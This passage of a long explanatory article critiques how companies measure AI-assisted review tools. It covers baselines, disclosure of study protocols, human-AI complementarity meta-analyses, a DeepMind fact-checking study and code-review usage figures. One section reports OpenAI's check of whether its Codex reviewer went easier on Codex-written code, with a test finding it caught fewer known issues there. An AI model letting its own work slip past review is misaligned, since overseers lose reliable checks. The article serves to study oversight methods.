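- what reviewers and graders knew about the study's purpose and about who had the tool
- how many of them worked for the company, and whether any reviewers also served as graders or came from the same pool
- every judgment, with a code in place of each person's name

Exclusions deserve special attention because they can inflate a tool's measured benefit. For example, if a company drops assisted reviewers who ignored the tool's comments, it removes people whom the tool didn't help.

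Most of the protocol can be described briefly. Mei and colleagues, for example, cover most of the essentials of their own study in a model paragraph. Some practical know-how never gets written down, but that doesn't justify withholding the rest.

The individual judgments can go in a simple data file. For the counterbalanced study above, three of its 1,000 rows might look like this:

| Reviewer | Item | Position in sequence | Tool | Minutes | Result | Grader |
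|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R07 | 4 | 1 | Yes | 12 | Found | G2 |
| R07 | 31 | 26 | No | 21 | Missed | G1 |
| R15 | 4 | 38 | No | 17 | Missed | G2 |

An outsider with the full file could calculate the correlation within reviewers, look for carry-over, or see whether two or three people account for most of the benefit. These checks are possible only if each person keeps the same code throughout. Pandita and colleagues note that standard evaluations usually lack such codes.

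### Privacy and labor objections

Replacing names with codes may not be enough to protect people. If only one of 20 reviewers has 15 years of experience, colleagues could recognize that person's rows and count the errors they missed. The company can reduce this risk by reporting experience in broad ranges, leaving out characteristics that only a few people share, and using new codes for every study. It should also withhold free-text comments that reveal who wrote them. If the remaining data would still identify people, an outside researcher could analyze the full file under a confidentiality agreement.

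Reviewers may also worry that a poor score will lead to less work in future, and contractors may not feel able to refuse to take part. The company can ask for consent before the study, let people opt out of having their data published without losing pay, and keep individual scores from managers. If it considers exact pay rates commercially sensitive, it can publish a range and explain what the pay depended on, since a fee per item and an hourly wage encourage different behavior.

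An independent ethics review could check these protections, but companies don't always have a process for one. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Some interviewees said the lack of formal ethics review in companies and nonprofits was an obstacle to research with people. One, a policy manager at a nonprofit, gets around it by funding student fellowships at universities, which can provide ethical oversight and more neutrality. A company could also have a university partner review its study.

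Good studies of people are also expensive. The researchers whom Bo and colleagues surveyed rated lack of time as the biggest barrier, followed by funding and access to participants. One interviewee couldn't run a study estimated to cost $300,000 after losing a grant, while another said a typical computational paper costs under $1,000. Cost may explain why a company tests its tool on only 20 people, but publishing the study's instructions adds almost nothing to that cost.

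## What the assisted reviewers are compared with

Suppose reviewers with a tool find 70 of the 100 errors in a task set. Nobody can tell from that number alone whether the tool is any good, because people might have found as many errors some other way. In this invented example, the company could choose any of five baselines:

| Baseline | Errors found | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers working alone | 50 | Whether the tool helps people |
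| Reviewers with an ordinary tool, such as a search engine | 60 | Whether AI adds anything to cheaper software |
| Reviewers working alone, with as much time or money as the assisted ones used | 62 | Whether the gain comes from the tool or from extra effort |
| Two reviewers working separately | 66 | Whether the tool is worth more than a second person |
| The tool working alone | 73 | Whether reviewers add anything to the tool |

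With the first baseline, the company could announce that its tool helps reviewers find 40% more errors. With the last, it would have to admit that the tool finds more errors without them. (CriticGPT, too, scored slightly higher alone than with contractors.)

The right baseline depends on the decision being made. If a person must approve every change anyway, a manager mainly needs to know whether people do better with the tool than without it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, accept this comparison where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. They add that people may be worth including even when AI is more accurate on average, if they prevent rare but very serious errors. Both points apply to AI oversight. But a company that says its human reviewers make a system safer still needs to compare the assisted reviewers with the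 tool alone.

### How a weak baseline creates a benefit

The easiest way for a company to show a large benefit without improving its tool is to compare assisted reviewers with reviewers who are rushed, untrained or missing information.

The study of debt collection cases by Worledge and colleagues, published in July 2026, shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. After giving all the law students 80 minutes of training, the researchers randomly assigned them to separate rooms to work with or without the AI's recommendations and citations. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each, and both groups had the same case files and checklist of legal requirements. This was a demanding baseline, because court staff spend about four minutes on a case and their standard procedure has no such checklist.

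In each group, 11 of the 204 case reviews involved a defect serious enough to block judgment. Unassisted students rejected eight of these cases and assisted students rejected nine. In a sample of 92 of the court's own cases, six had such defects, but the court rejected none on these grounds. If the researchers had used the court's record as their baseline, they could have reported that the tool raised detection from 0% to 82%. Students without the tool reached 73%, so most of that improvement would have come from the training, the checklist and the extra time.

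The tool still helped against this stronger baseline, so the study is one of the better positive results for assisted review. With the tool, students made 62% fewer errors on the requirement about the balance owed and roughly half as many on two others. The average time per requirement fell from about 49 seconds to 37.

A third group of students, given searchable files but no AI recommendations, would have shown how much of the benefit came from search. The files averaged about 55 pages, and some were scanned images, which the tool converted to text before searching. The largest time savings were mostly on requirements that made students look for facts across many pages.

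### People and AI together against either alone

Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. To compare different kinds of scores, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction.

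People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The same experiments therefore support both the claim that AI helps people and the claim that people and AI together do worse than the better of them alone.

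Much depended on which was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. The paper illustrates this with experiments by another team, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
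| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. That would be a problem for oversight, which matters most on tasks where AI outperforms its reviewers.

The average loss may not hold in every setting. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on AI oversight, points out that the analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022–23. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed the same set of studies and found that most gave participants little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. When the AI explained its advice and participants found out whether they had been right, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone. Explanations without this feedback were associated with losses. Experiments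 that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that feedback caused the improvement.

Most of the AI in those experiments was also not generative. For the newer *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents find experiments with generative AI and extract the results. By late October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but lost to the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the loss to 0.20. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Still, the pattern matches the earlier one, and the two analyses share almost no studies. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a separate meta-analysis of 52 health care studies, in which people with AI also beat both people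 alone and AI alone less often than expected.

Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes (9%) came with a result for the AI alone. Most researchers therefore published only the comparison with people alone, which tends to favor AI assistance. Even those gains may be overstated, because smaller experiments in both analyses tended to show larger gains over people alone, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. Neither analysis found significant evidence of this pattern when the baseline was whichever did better alone, people or AI.

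### Ordinary tools and second reviewers

Reviewers might do better than unassisted reviewers by using software that needs no AI model. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people check AI-generated answers about three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full, searchable article, another saw three passages chosen by a standard search-engine method, and a third saw an explanation written by an AI model.

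| | Full article | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. A company selling the AI explanations could therefore announce that they made checking 45% faster with no significant loss of accuracy. The last row shows what that announcement would leave out. It follows from the other figures:

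share of wrong answers accepted = (share of all answers accepted − accuracy + 30%) ÷ 60%

With the AI explanations, people missed (86.5 − 80.8 + 30) ÷ 60, or about 60%, of the wrong answers and caught only about 40%. With the retrieved passages, they caught twice as many and took less than eight seconds longer. However, Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify each answer. A model told to look for mistakes might have been more useful.

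Equal time matters because people usually find more errors when they look for longer. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) controlled for this when testing a visual display for finding flaws in AI-written explanations. Sixteen AI researchers and practitioners used it for ten minutes and a spreadsheet-style display of the same information for another ten. They flagged an average of 2.44 possible problems when using the visual display and 1.69 when using the spreadsheet. Extra time or information can't explain the difference, but false alarms could, because nobody independently checked whether the problems were real.

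For work important enough for two reviewers, the company should also compare its tool with a second human reviewer. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, Kim and colleagues found that an AI reviewer's criticisms overlapped with a human reviewer's 5.1% of the time, while two human reviewers' criticisms overlapped 3.4% of the time. Adding an AI reviewer to a human reviewer would therefore add nearly as many new points as adding another human. But the AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped with each other 20.9% of the time, so a second AI reviewer would add fewer new points.

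### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Jain and colleagues' October 2025 study of fact-checking included several of these baselines. Their assistant was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model, so its accuracy is a poor guide to current tools. The comparisons are still useful because the researchers repeated them as the reviewers gained experience.

On the 1,918 sentences, people working alone were right 75.1% of the time and the AI alone 87.7%. The researchers then combined the two. They accepted the AI's rating when its confidence was above 62% and used the majority verdict of several people for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority verdict 71.3%. The AI was right on about 92.4% of the rest, so the combined accuracy was:

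(1,638 × 92.4% + 280 × 71.3%) ÷ 1,918 = 89.3%

This was significantly better than the AI alone. The researchers acknowledge that the result may look slightly better than it would on new sentences, because they chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they measured it on.

A second wave tested whether the assistant could help people with the 280 difficult sentences. The paper refers to ten forms of assistance, but one of the ten groups was an unassisted baseline. Eight groups saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw arguments for opposite verdicts. Each group had about 72 people, and nobody was in more than one.

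Only one form significantly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. It showed search results and selected quotations, which the researchers call evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict. The p-value was 0.023, but this was one of nine comparisons with the baseline. If no form had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of getting at least one p-value that low would still be 19%.

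The results make more sense when split by whether the AI's verdict was right:

| What reviewers saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. Showing the reasoning and verdict helped more than evidence alone when the AI was right but led to severe over-reliance when the AI was wrong, a difference that is barely visible in the overall column.

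Split results also let outsiders estimate what would happen with a more or less accurate tool:

change in accuracy = (share of items where the tool is right × change on those items) + (share where it is wrong × change on those items)

Showing the verdict raised accuracy by about 15 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 where it was wrong. If reviewers reacted the same way elsewhere, showing the verdict would therefore help them overall if the AI were right more than about half the time. Showing only the evidence didn't lower accuracy in either case, so it would be safer for a company that doesn't know how accurate its tool is on new work.

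Researchers can also measure reliance against each person's first answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions before and after seeing AI advice. When their first answer was right, the AI misled them 1.7% of the time, and they missed 3.9% of opportunities to correct a wrong answer. When two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time. But Jain and colleagues note from earlier research that making people commit to an answer first can itself reduce over-reliance. This method may underestimate over-reliance on tools that show their verdict immediately.

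In the first wave of the DeepMind study, taking a majority vote raised unassisted accuracy on the full set from 75.1% to 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for what appears to be the same figure.) Offering a bonus for accuracy raised unassisted reviewers' score on the 280 sentences only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which was not significant. However, reviewers with both the bonus and the evidence scored 72.4%, which was no longer significantly better than the unassisted group with the same bonus. All forms of assistance also made reviewers slower. No group spent the same extra time without the tool, so some of the benefit of evidence could have come from working more slowly.

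### When the baseline improves

In a third wave, the researchers gave evidence to a larger group of reviewers to get majority votes. The combination of those votes and the AI's confident ratings was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% when unassisted reviewers' ratings were used instead. This is the paper's best result, but the unassisted ratings came from the first wave, while the third was open to everyone who had taken part before. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the higher figure.

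A fourth wave shows how much practice could matter. By then, unassisted people were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. The combined results were:

| Wave | What reviewers saw | Accuracy combined with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing from the AI | 89.3% |
| Third | Search results and evidence | 91.3% |
| Fourth | Nothing from the AI | 90.3% |
| Fourth | Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
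| Fourth | Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Fourth | All of these and the AI's confidence | 88.9% |

Combined accuracy without any assistance was one point higher than in the first wave, which is half of the gain that the paper attributes to evidence in its main comparison. Among people who worked in the same wave, evidence added only 0.2 points, or about four sentences out of 1,918. Showing the full output with the AI's confidence lowered individual accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

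Practice may account for more or less than half of the two-point gain. Reviewers in the fourth wave had probably practiced more than those in the third, so the one-point rise may overstate the effect of practice. But majority votes in the fourth wave used about 3.6 ratings per sentence, compared with an average of 5.5 in the first. Fewer votes usually make the majority less reliable, so the rise may also understate the effect.

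The second wave offers a separate check, because its assisted and unassisted groups worked over the same period. Evidence improved individual accuracy by six points on 280 sentences, which equals 0.9 points on the full set of 1,918 (6 × 280 ÷ 1,918). Voting could have made that benefit larger. Evidence probably contributed about one of the two points while reviewers were inexperienced, and almost nothing once they had improved.

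Practice may not be the only reason the reviewers improved. They had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks, and weaker reviewers may have been more likely to leave. Whatever the reason, a company that compares this month's assisted reviewers with last year's unassisted ones will credit the tool with any improvement in the reviewers. It can avoid this mistake by testing both groups at the same time and assigning people to them at random.

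Readers can find this problem only because Jain and colleagues reported each wave separately, including the one that undercut their best result. If they had published only the 89.3% and 91.3% figures, the gain would have looked like the effect of the tool.

Jain also led a follow-up on a wider range of tasks, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). It used 1,886 questions from nine sources, including tests of reading long documents and detecting deception. The researchers showed people the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a short explanation. On 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, this help raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, so assisted people did almost ten points better than unassisted people but less than one point better than the AI.

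The suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but the 5.3-point change where it was wrong was not statistically significant. Combining people's and the AI's answers by confidence raised accuracy on 952 test questions from 68.9% to 69.3%, also a much smaller gain than in the fact-checking study. Xu and colleagues say their study was too small to detect such a difference reliably.

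There was also little room for improvement, because the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. On the deception tests, the AI's confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so confidence was no guide to when to ask a person. However, the participants were members of the public, and experts might have corrected more of the AI's mistakes.

### What to disclose

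A company should report every baseline it ran, including those that made the tool look worse, and say which plausible ones it didn't run. For each group, it should also publish:

- the dates on which people worked
- their skill, their previous practice with the task and the tool, and whether anyone told them which of their answers were right
- the time and cost per item, including the cost of running the tool
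- the results on items where the tool was right and on items where it was wrong, with the number of each

The last item matters because a good average can hide over-reliance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends the same split after three studies in which people's ability to recover from AI errors varied with the task and the kind of support.

Companies can use an existing checklist when describing the unassisted group. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines in evaluations of AI models and published their checklist and data. They argue that such baselines are often not rigorous or well documented enough to support claims that AI outperforms people. They studied comparisons between people and AI, but unassisted reviewers in a test of an oversight tool are also a human baseline.

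Much of this information fits in one table. In this invented example, a company tests its tool on 400 items, and the tool's verdict is right on 320 of them:

| Group, all tested March 2–13 | Previous reviews (median) | Minutes per item | Cost per item | Accuracy where the tool was right | Accuracy where it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 40 | 12 | $12 | 75% | 60% | 72% |
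| Reviewers alone, with extra time | 42 | 15 | $15 | 79% | 64% | 76% |
| Reviewers with the tool | 41 | 15 | $16 | 90% | 45% | 81% |
| The tool alone | – | – | $1 | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The company's announcement would probably say that the tool raises accuracy from 72% to 81%. A customer could see from the table that extra time explains about four of those nine points, and that assisted reviewers are only one point more accurate than the tool alone but cost 16 times as much. A safety team would notice that reviewers catch fewer of the tool's mistakes when they use it.

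In studies where the tool gives a verdict on every item, the company will usually have the tool-alone results already, and splitting the results by whether the tool was right needs no new data. An equal-time group means paying more reviewers, which companies can reasonably object to, so it makes most sense when assisted reviewers take longer. If they are faster, as in the debt collection study, extra time can't explain their advantage.

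The company should rerun the unassisted baseline when its reviewers have become more experienced, and retest the tool alone after each major update. Otherwise it may keep advertising a gain measured before its reviewers improved, or keep asking people to correct a tool that has become more accurate than they are.

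## Usage figures from tools already in service

Experiments with several baselines are expensive, so companies more often publish figures from a tool's everyday use, such as how often programmers change their code after the tool comments on it or rate a comment as useful. These figures cover real work and cost little to collect. But most describe only the comments the tool made, so they leave out the errors it missed. They also rarely show what people would have caught without the tool.

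### What OpenAI and Anthropic count

OpenAI's figures for its Codex code reviewer come from the December 2025 post by Trębacz and colleagues. Anthropic's figures for Code Review, a competing product, come from its March 2026 announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*.

| Published figure | Numerator | Denominator | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, 52.7% | Comments that the author addressed with a code change | The tool's comments | How OpenAI linked changes to comments, and how many comments there were |
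| Codex, 36% | Pull requests on which the tool commented | Pull requests written entirely by Codex | The same share for human-written pull requests |
| Codex, 46% and 53% | Comments that led to a code change | Comments on Codex-written (46%) and human-written (53%) pull requests | Whether the two kinds were similar in size and difficulty |
| Codex, over 80% | Positive reactions | Reactions to comments | How many comments got a reaction |
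| Code Review, from 16% to 54% | Pull requests with "substantive" review comments | Pull requests at Anthropic, before and after the tool | What makes a comment substantive, who wrote the comments, and the dates |
| Code Review, under 1% | Findings that engineers marked incorrect | The tool's findings | How many findings anyone rated |

Authors often had Codex make the change for them, which makes it easy to accept a comment without checking it. Some authors would have found the problem themselves. Even if OpenAI's count is accurate, 52.7% is not the share of comments that prevented an error.

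The comparison between 46% and 53% matters more for safety, because the same underlying model writes the code and reviews it. Trębacz and colleagues wanted to know whether the model was learning to get its own code past review. They concluded that the reviewer remained similarly effective on both kinds of code, though they acknowledged that the two kinds may differ. However, if the model can't recognize a mistake, it won't comment on it, and a missing comment can't lower either percentage. Another test in the same post is more concerning, because the reviewer consistently found a larger share of the known issues in OpenAI's human-written code than in its Codex-written code. Even this test included only issues that people had already identified.

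The 52.7% figure also seems to describe mostly human-written code. If all three percentages cover the same comments, at most about one comment in eight was on a Codex-written pull request, because a larger share would have brought the average below 52.7%.

The share of Anthropic's pull requests that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* reported that the comments behind the 16% came from human reviewers. Anthropic doesn't say who wrote the comments in either period, but the 54% probably includes comments from its tool, which now comments on nearly every pull request in which it finds something. If so, the figure could rise while people catch fewer errors. Suppose that human reviewers used to comment on 16 of every 100 pull requests. Now the tool comments on 50 and people comment on 8, including 4 that the tool also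 commented on. The total is 50 + 8 − 4, or 54, although people comment half as often as before.

The pull requests may have changed too. According to Anthropic, the tool reports findings on 31% of pull requests with under 50 changed lines and on 84% of those with over 1,000. If a company had only these two sizes, and large pull requests grew from 20% to 50% of the total, the share with findings would rise from about 42% to 58% without any improvement in the tool. Anthropic's code output per engineer tripled in the year before the announcement, so the sizes of its pull requests may well have changed.

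The figure of under 1% depends on how many people gave a rating. According to *Code Review*, Anthropic's documentation for the product, each comment customers receive has a thumbs-up button for useful findings and a thumbs-down button for findings that are "wrong or noisy," and Anthropic collects the counts after the pull request merges. Rating is optional. The announcement doesn't say whether Anthropic's own engineers used the same system.

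Suppose a tool produces 1,000 findings and programmers rate 50 of them, 41 as useful and 9 as wrong. The company could truthfully report that programmers marked fewer than 1% of findings wrong (9 of 1,000), or that over 80% of reactions were positive (41 of 50). A critic could truthfully reply that 18% of the rated findings were marked wrong (9 of 50).

Any of these percentages may differ from the tool's true error rate. The true rate would be 0.9% if all 950 unrated findings were right and 95.9% if they were all wrong. If programmers had rated 900 findings and marked 9 wrong, the range would be only 0.9% to 10.9%. The 18% could be too high, because people may be more likely to press a button when a comment annoys them, or too low, because they may ignore bad comments.

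### Why a high acceptance rate can hide missed errors

The acceptance rate is the share of a tool's comments that people act on. It resembles precision, since both have the tool's reports as their denominator. Neither can show how many errors the tool missed. Here are two invented tools reviewing code that contains 100 real errors, assuming that programmers act on a comment only when it is right:

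| | Cautious tool | Thorough tool |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 20 | 100 |
| Comments that programmers act on | 18 | 60 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 60% |
| Errors missed | 82 | 40 |

A company that advertises its tool's acceptance rate could raise it by making the tool comment less. One safeguard is to also publish the number of accepted comments per pull request. *Building a better Bugbot*, about Cursor's code-review tool, reports both. Over about 40 major experiments, the share of reported bugs that programmers fixed rose from around 52% to over 70%, and the number of fixed bugs per pull request more than doubled. Commenting less could not have produced the second result. Neither measure includes the bugs that Bugbot missed.

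The experiment with 29 developers showed that more comments don't necessarily make a better review, and GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* acknowledges this. GitHub tracks reactions to the comments and whether programmers resolve the flagged issues before merging. It also runs internal tests on known issues.

Acceptance is an imperfect measure of whether a reviewer's comment is correct. In a talk about the Codex reviewer, Trębacz described several comments that had looked wrong at first but turned out, after an hour of investigation, to be right. A programmer with less time would have rejected them. A programmer in a hurry might also accept a harmless but unnecessary change because making it is quicker than arguing.

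OpenAI has published at least one usage figure that does concern missed errors. Datadog, which makes monitoring software, ran Codex on old pull requests that had led to incidents. OpenAI reports that Datadog's engineers confirmed the tool's feedback would have made a difference in more than ten cases, roughly 22% of the incidents examined. Human reviewers had approved all these changes, so the result is decent evidence that Codex can catch serious errors that people miss.

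But those numbers imply only about 50 incidents, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 35%. The engineers probably knew what had gone wrong, and a comment that looks decisive in hindsight might not have persuaded anyone at the time. The test also used only changes that people had wrongly approved, so it can't show how the tool compares with people on ordinary changes.

### What outsiders can measure on public repositories

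Many open-source projects review code in public on GitHub, so anyone can collect a tool's comments and see what happened next. Several large studies did this in 2026, and their results vary widely.

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,791 comments that five tools made in 342 Python projects. They counted a comment as resolved if someone on the project marked its discussion thread as resolved. Claude made only 28 of the comments and another tool, Devin, only 50, so the researchers left both out of their comparison, and the study gives no useful acceptance rate for Claude.

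Cursor made its own comparison on public projects. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, explains that an AI judge checked whether programmers had addressed each comment by the time the pull request merged. The two methods rank the same tools differently:

| Tool | Threads marked resolved (Cynthia and colleagues) | Comments addressed by merge (Zhao) |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 72.9% | 46.7% |
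| Cursor | 67.2% | 78.1% |
| Codex | 54.8% | 45.1% |

Cursor's tool comes first in Cursor's comparison and second in the academic one. This doesn't prove bias, because the two comparisons use different projects, periods and definitions. People may mark a thread as resolved because they have fixed the problem or because they just want to close the discussion. An AI judge avoids this ambiguity but makes other errors.

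The tools also made different kinds of comments. About 89% of the Codex comments that people resolved concerned code that was missing or didn't work correctly, compared with 18% for Copilot, which commented more on documentation and alternative approaches. By the researchers' measure, programmers found 75.5% of comments with ready-made replacement code useful, compared with 64.6% of the others. A company could therefore raise its rate by attaching a fix to each comment, without finding any more errors.

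The academic study gives reason to doubt Zhao's treatment of unresolved comments as false positives. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of comments that nobody had marked as resolved. In 114 of them (24%), the programmer had accepted the comment. The rest included wrong comments, but also deliberate design choices and postponed fixes.

The paper gives December 2023 as the cutoff for pull requests, which must be a mistake because the newest of the five tools appeared a year later. Readers can't tell exactly which versions of the tools it covers.

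A study of CodeRabbit, another widely used code reviewer, is a real example of the problem with denominators. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found 332,693 CodeRabbit comments in 239 projects but analyzed only the 31,073 that developers had replied to. Of those, developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%, and the remaining 7.3% started a discussion. An AI model classified most of the replies after the researchers had classified 297 by hand.

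Developers who agree with a comment may fix the code without replying, while those who disagree have more reason to explain. The rejection rate among all comments could therefore be much lower than 56.3%. The researchers identified 7,570 false positives, which is 24% of the comments with a reply and 2.3% of all comments. A critic could quote the 24% and CodeRabbit the 2.3%, but no one knows how many of the 301,620 comments without a reply were wrong.

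The lowest figure comes from *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), which covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects. Among suggestions that included replacement code, projects adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 made by AI tools, compared with 56.5% of the 25,673 made by people.

Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if it passed a strict test:

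1. A later commit in the same pull request changed the exact line to which the suggestion referred.
2. The new code was more similar to the suggestion than to the original code.
3. Nobody reversed the change, and the pull request merged.

A suggestion fails this test if the programmer agrees that there is a bug but fixes it another way. The researchers examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that someone had responded to. The most common reason for non-adoption, at 28.7%, was that the suggested code was wrong. In another 24.0% of cases, the programmer had made a different fix. If that share held for all unadopted suggestions, counting such fixes would raise the adoption rate from 16.6% to about 37%. This is only a rough guide to how much the definition matters, because suggestions that get a response may not be typical.

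The gap between people and AI probably reflects more than the quality of the suggestions. People offered replacement code in 21% of the conversations they started, and AI tools did so in 57% of theirs, so people may have offered it mainly when the fix was obvious. A human reviewer can also withhold approval until the author makes a change. But even among suggestions about defects, only 16.7% of those from AI tools were adopted, compared with 53.7% of those from people.

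The study also found that related code changes followed 22.5% of a random sample of 383 reviews started by Claude Code, compared with 31.2% for AI tools overall. The data end in November 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Code Review, so they cover an earlier way of using Claude and can't contradict the company's figures for the new product.

Low rates on public projects don't refute the higher rates companies publish. A company's employees work on code the tool's makers know well, and may have been told to deal with every comment. Volunteers on an open-source project can ignore a tool they didn't choose. To test OpenAI's 52.7% figure, an outsider would have to apply OpenAI's definition to OpenAI's comments, and both are private.

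### Developers who felt faster but were slower

A thumbs-up records a user's impression, which can be wrong about whether a tool helps. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. After a developer described a task and predicted how long it would take, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on it.

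Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had reduced it by 20%.

The developers reported most of the task times used in this calculation. Their own records therefore showed the slowdown, even though their overall impression was wrong. A company that wants to know whether its tool saves time should record how long each task takes rather than ask people afterward how much the tool helped.

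The slowdown is a poor guide to current tools because the trial was small, the 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, and the AI models are long out of date. METR (2025) considered the finding that people estimate the speedup poorly much more robust than the claim that AI slows developers down.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for developers from its first trial, and 4% less for new recruits. Both 95% intervals included zero. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The estimates therefore probably understate the speedup. A participant in the first trial also wrote about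 withholding important or daunting tasks for the same reason, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*.

Surveys avoid that problem but again depend on impressions. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain.

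These studies are about writing software, not reviewing it, so they don't show that people rate review comments badly. Judging whether one comment is right is easier than estimating how long a whole task would have taken without AI. But reviewers who correctly rate a comment as useful may still be wrong that the tool improves their reviews, because judging that requires comparing reviews done with and without it, the kind of comparison that the developers got wrong.

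### What companies could add

Despite these problems, usage data can provide evidence that experiments can't. They cover real errors at the rate they normally occur, and the people who respond to the comments know the code. Trębacz said in the talk that even very experienced engineers hired by OpenAI to evaluate comments struggled to judge them, because the code wasn't theirs. Usage data can also reveal errors too rare to appear in a test of a few hundred items, since by October 2025 the Codex reviewer was handling over 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Anthropic describes one such case, a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's login system. The engineer said they wouldn't have noticed the problem on their own.

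The cheapest improvement is to publish definitions and response rates. For an invented code reviewer, that might look like this:

> From April to June, the tool made 12,400 comments on our employees' pull requests. Authors rated 1,116 of them (9%) and marked 190 of those as wrong (17%). Two engineers from outside the tool's team checked 300 of the unrated comments, chosen at random, and judged 75 wrong (25%). We count a comment as acted on if the author changed the code to fix the problem it describes, by any method, before merging.

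The check of unrated comments matters most here because it shows that the ratings alone would have made the tool look better than it is. The company should also report results by severity, since a high acceptance rate for minor findings is weak evidence that the tool helps reviewers.

To learn what errors a tool misses, a company has to examine changes the tool did not comment on. Suppose a tool reviews 10,000 pull requests and reports serious errors in 1,000, of which engineers confirm 600. Auditors then carefully review 300 pull requests chosen at random from the other 9,000 and find serious errors in 6, or 2%. That suggests about 180 of the 9,000 have serious errors, so the tool caught about 600 of 780 faulty pull requests, or 77%.

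Because of sampling error, the 95% interval for the 2% figure runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%, which puts recall between about 61% and 88%. The auditors will also miss some errors, so the recall estimate is probably too high. Even so, an outsider would learn more from it than from any acceptance rate, and a company that reviews thousands of changes a week can review 300 of them twice.

Showing that fewer errors reach users takes a comparison group, and the easiest time to create one is when the company introduces the tool. In a staggered rollout, every team gets the tool eventually, but chance decides which teams get it first. Here are invented results, measured as serious bugs that surfaced after release per 1,000 pull requests:

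| | Quarter before the rollout | Quarter after it began | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with the tool | 30 | 24 | −6 |
| Teams still waiting for it | 30 | 27 | −3 |

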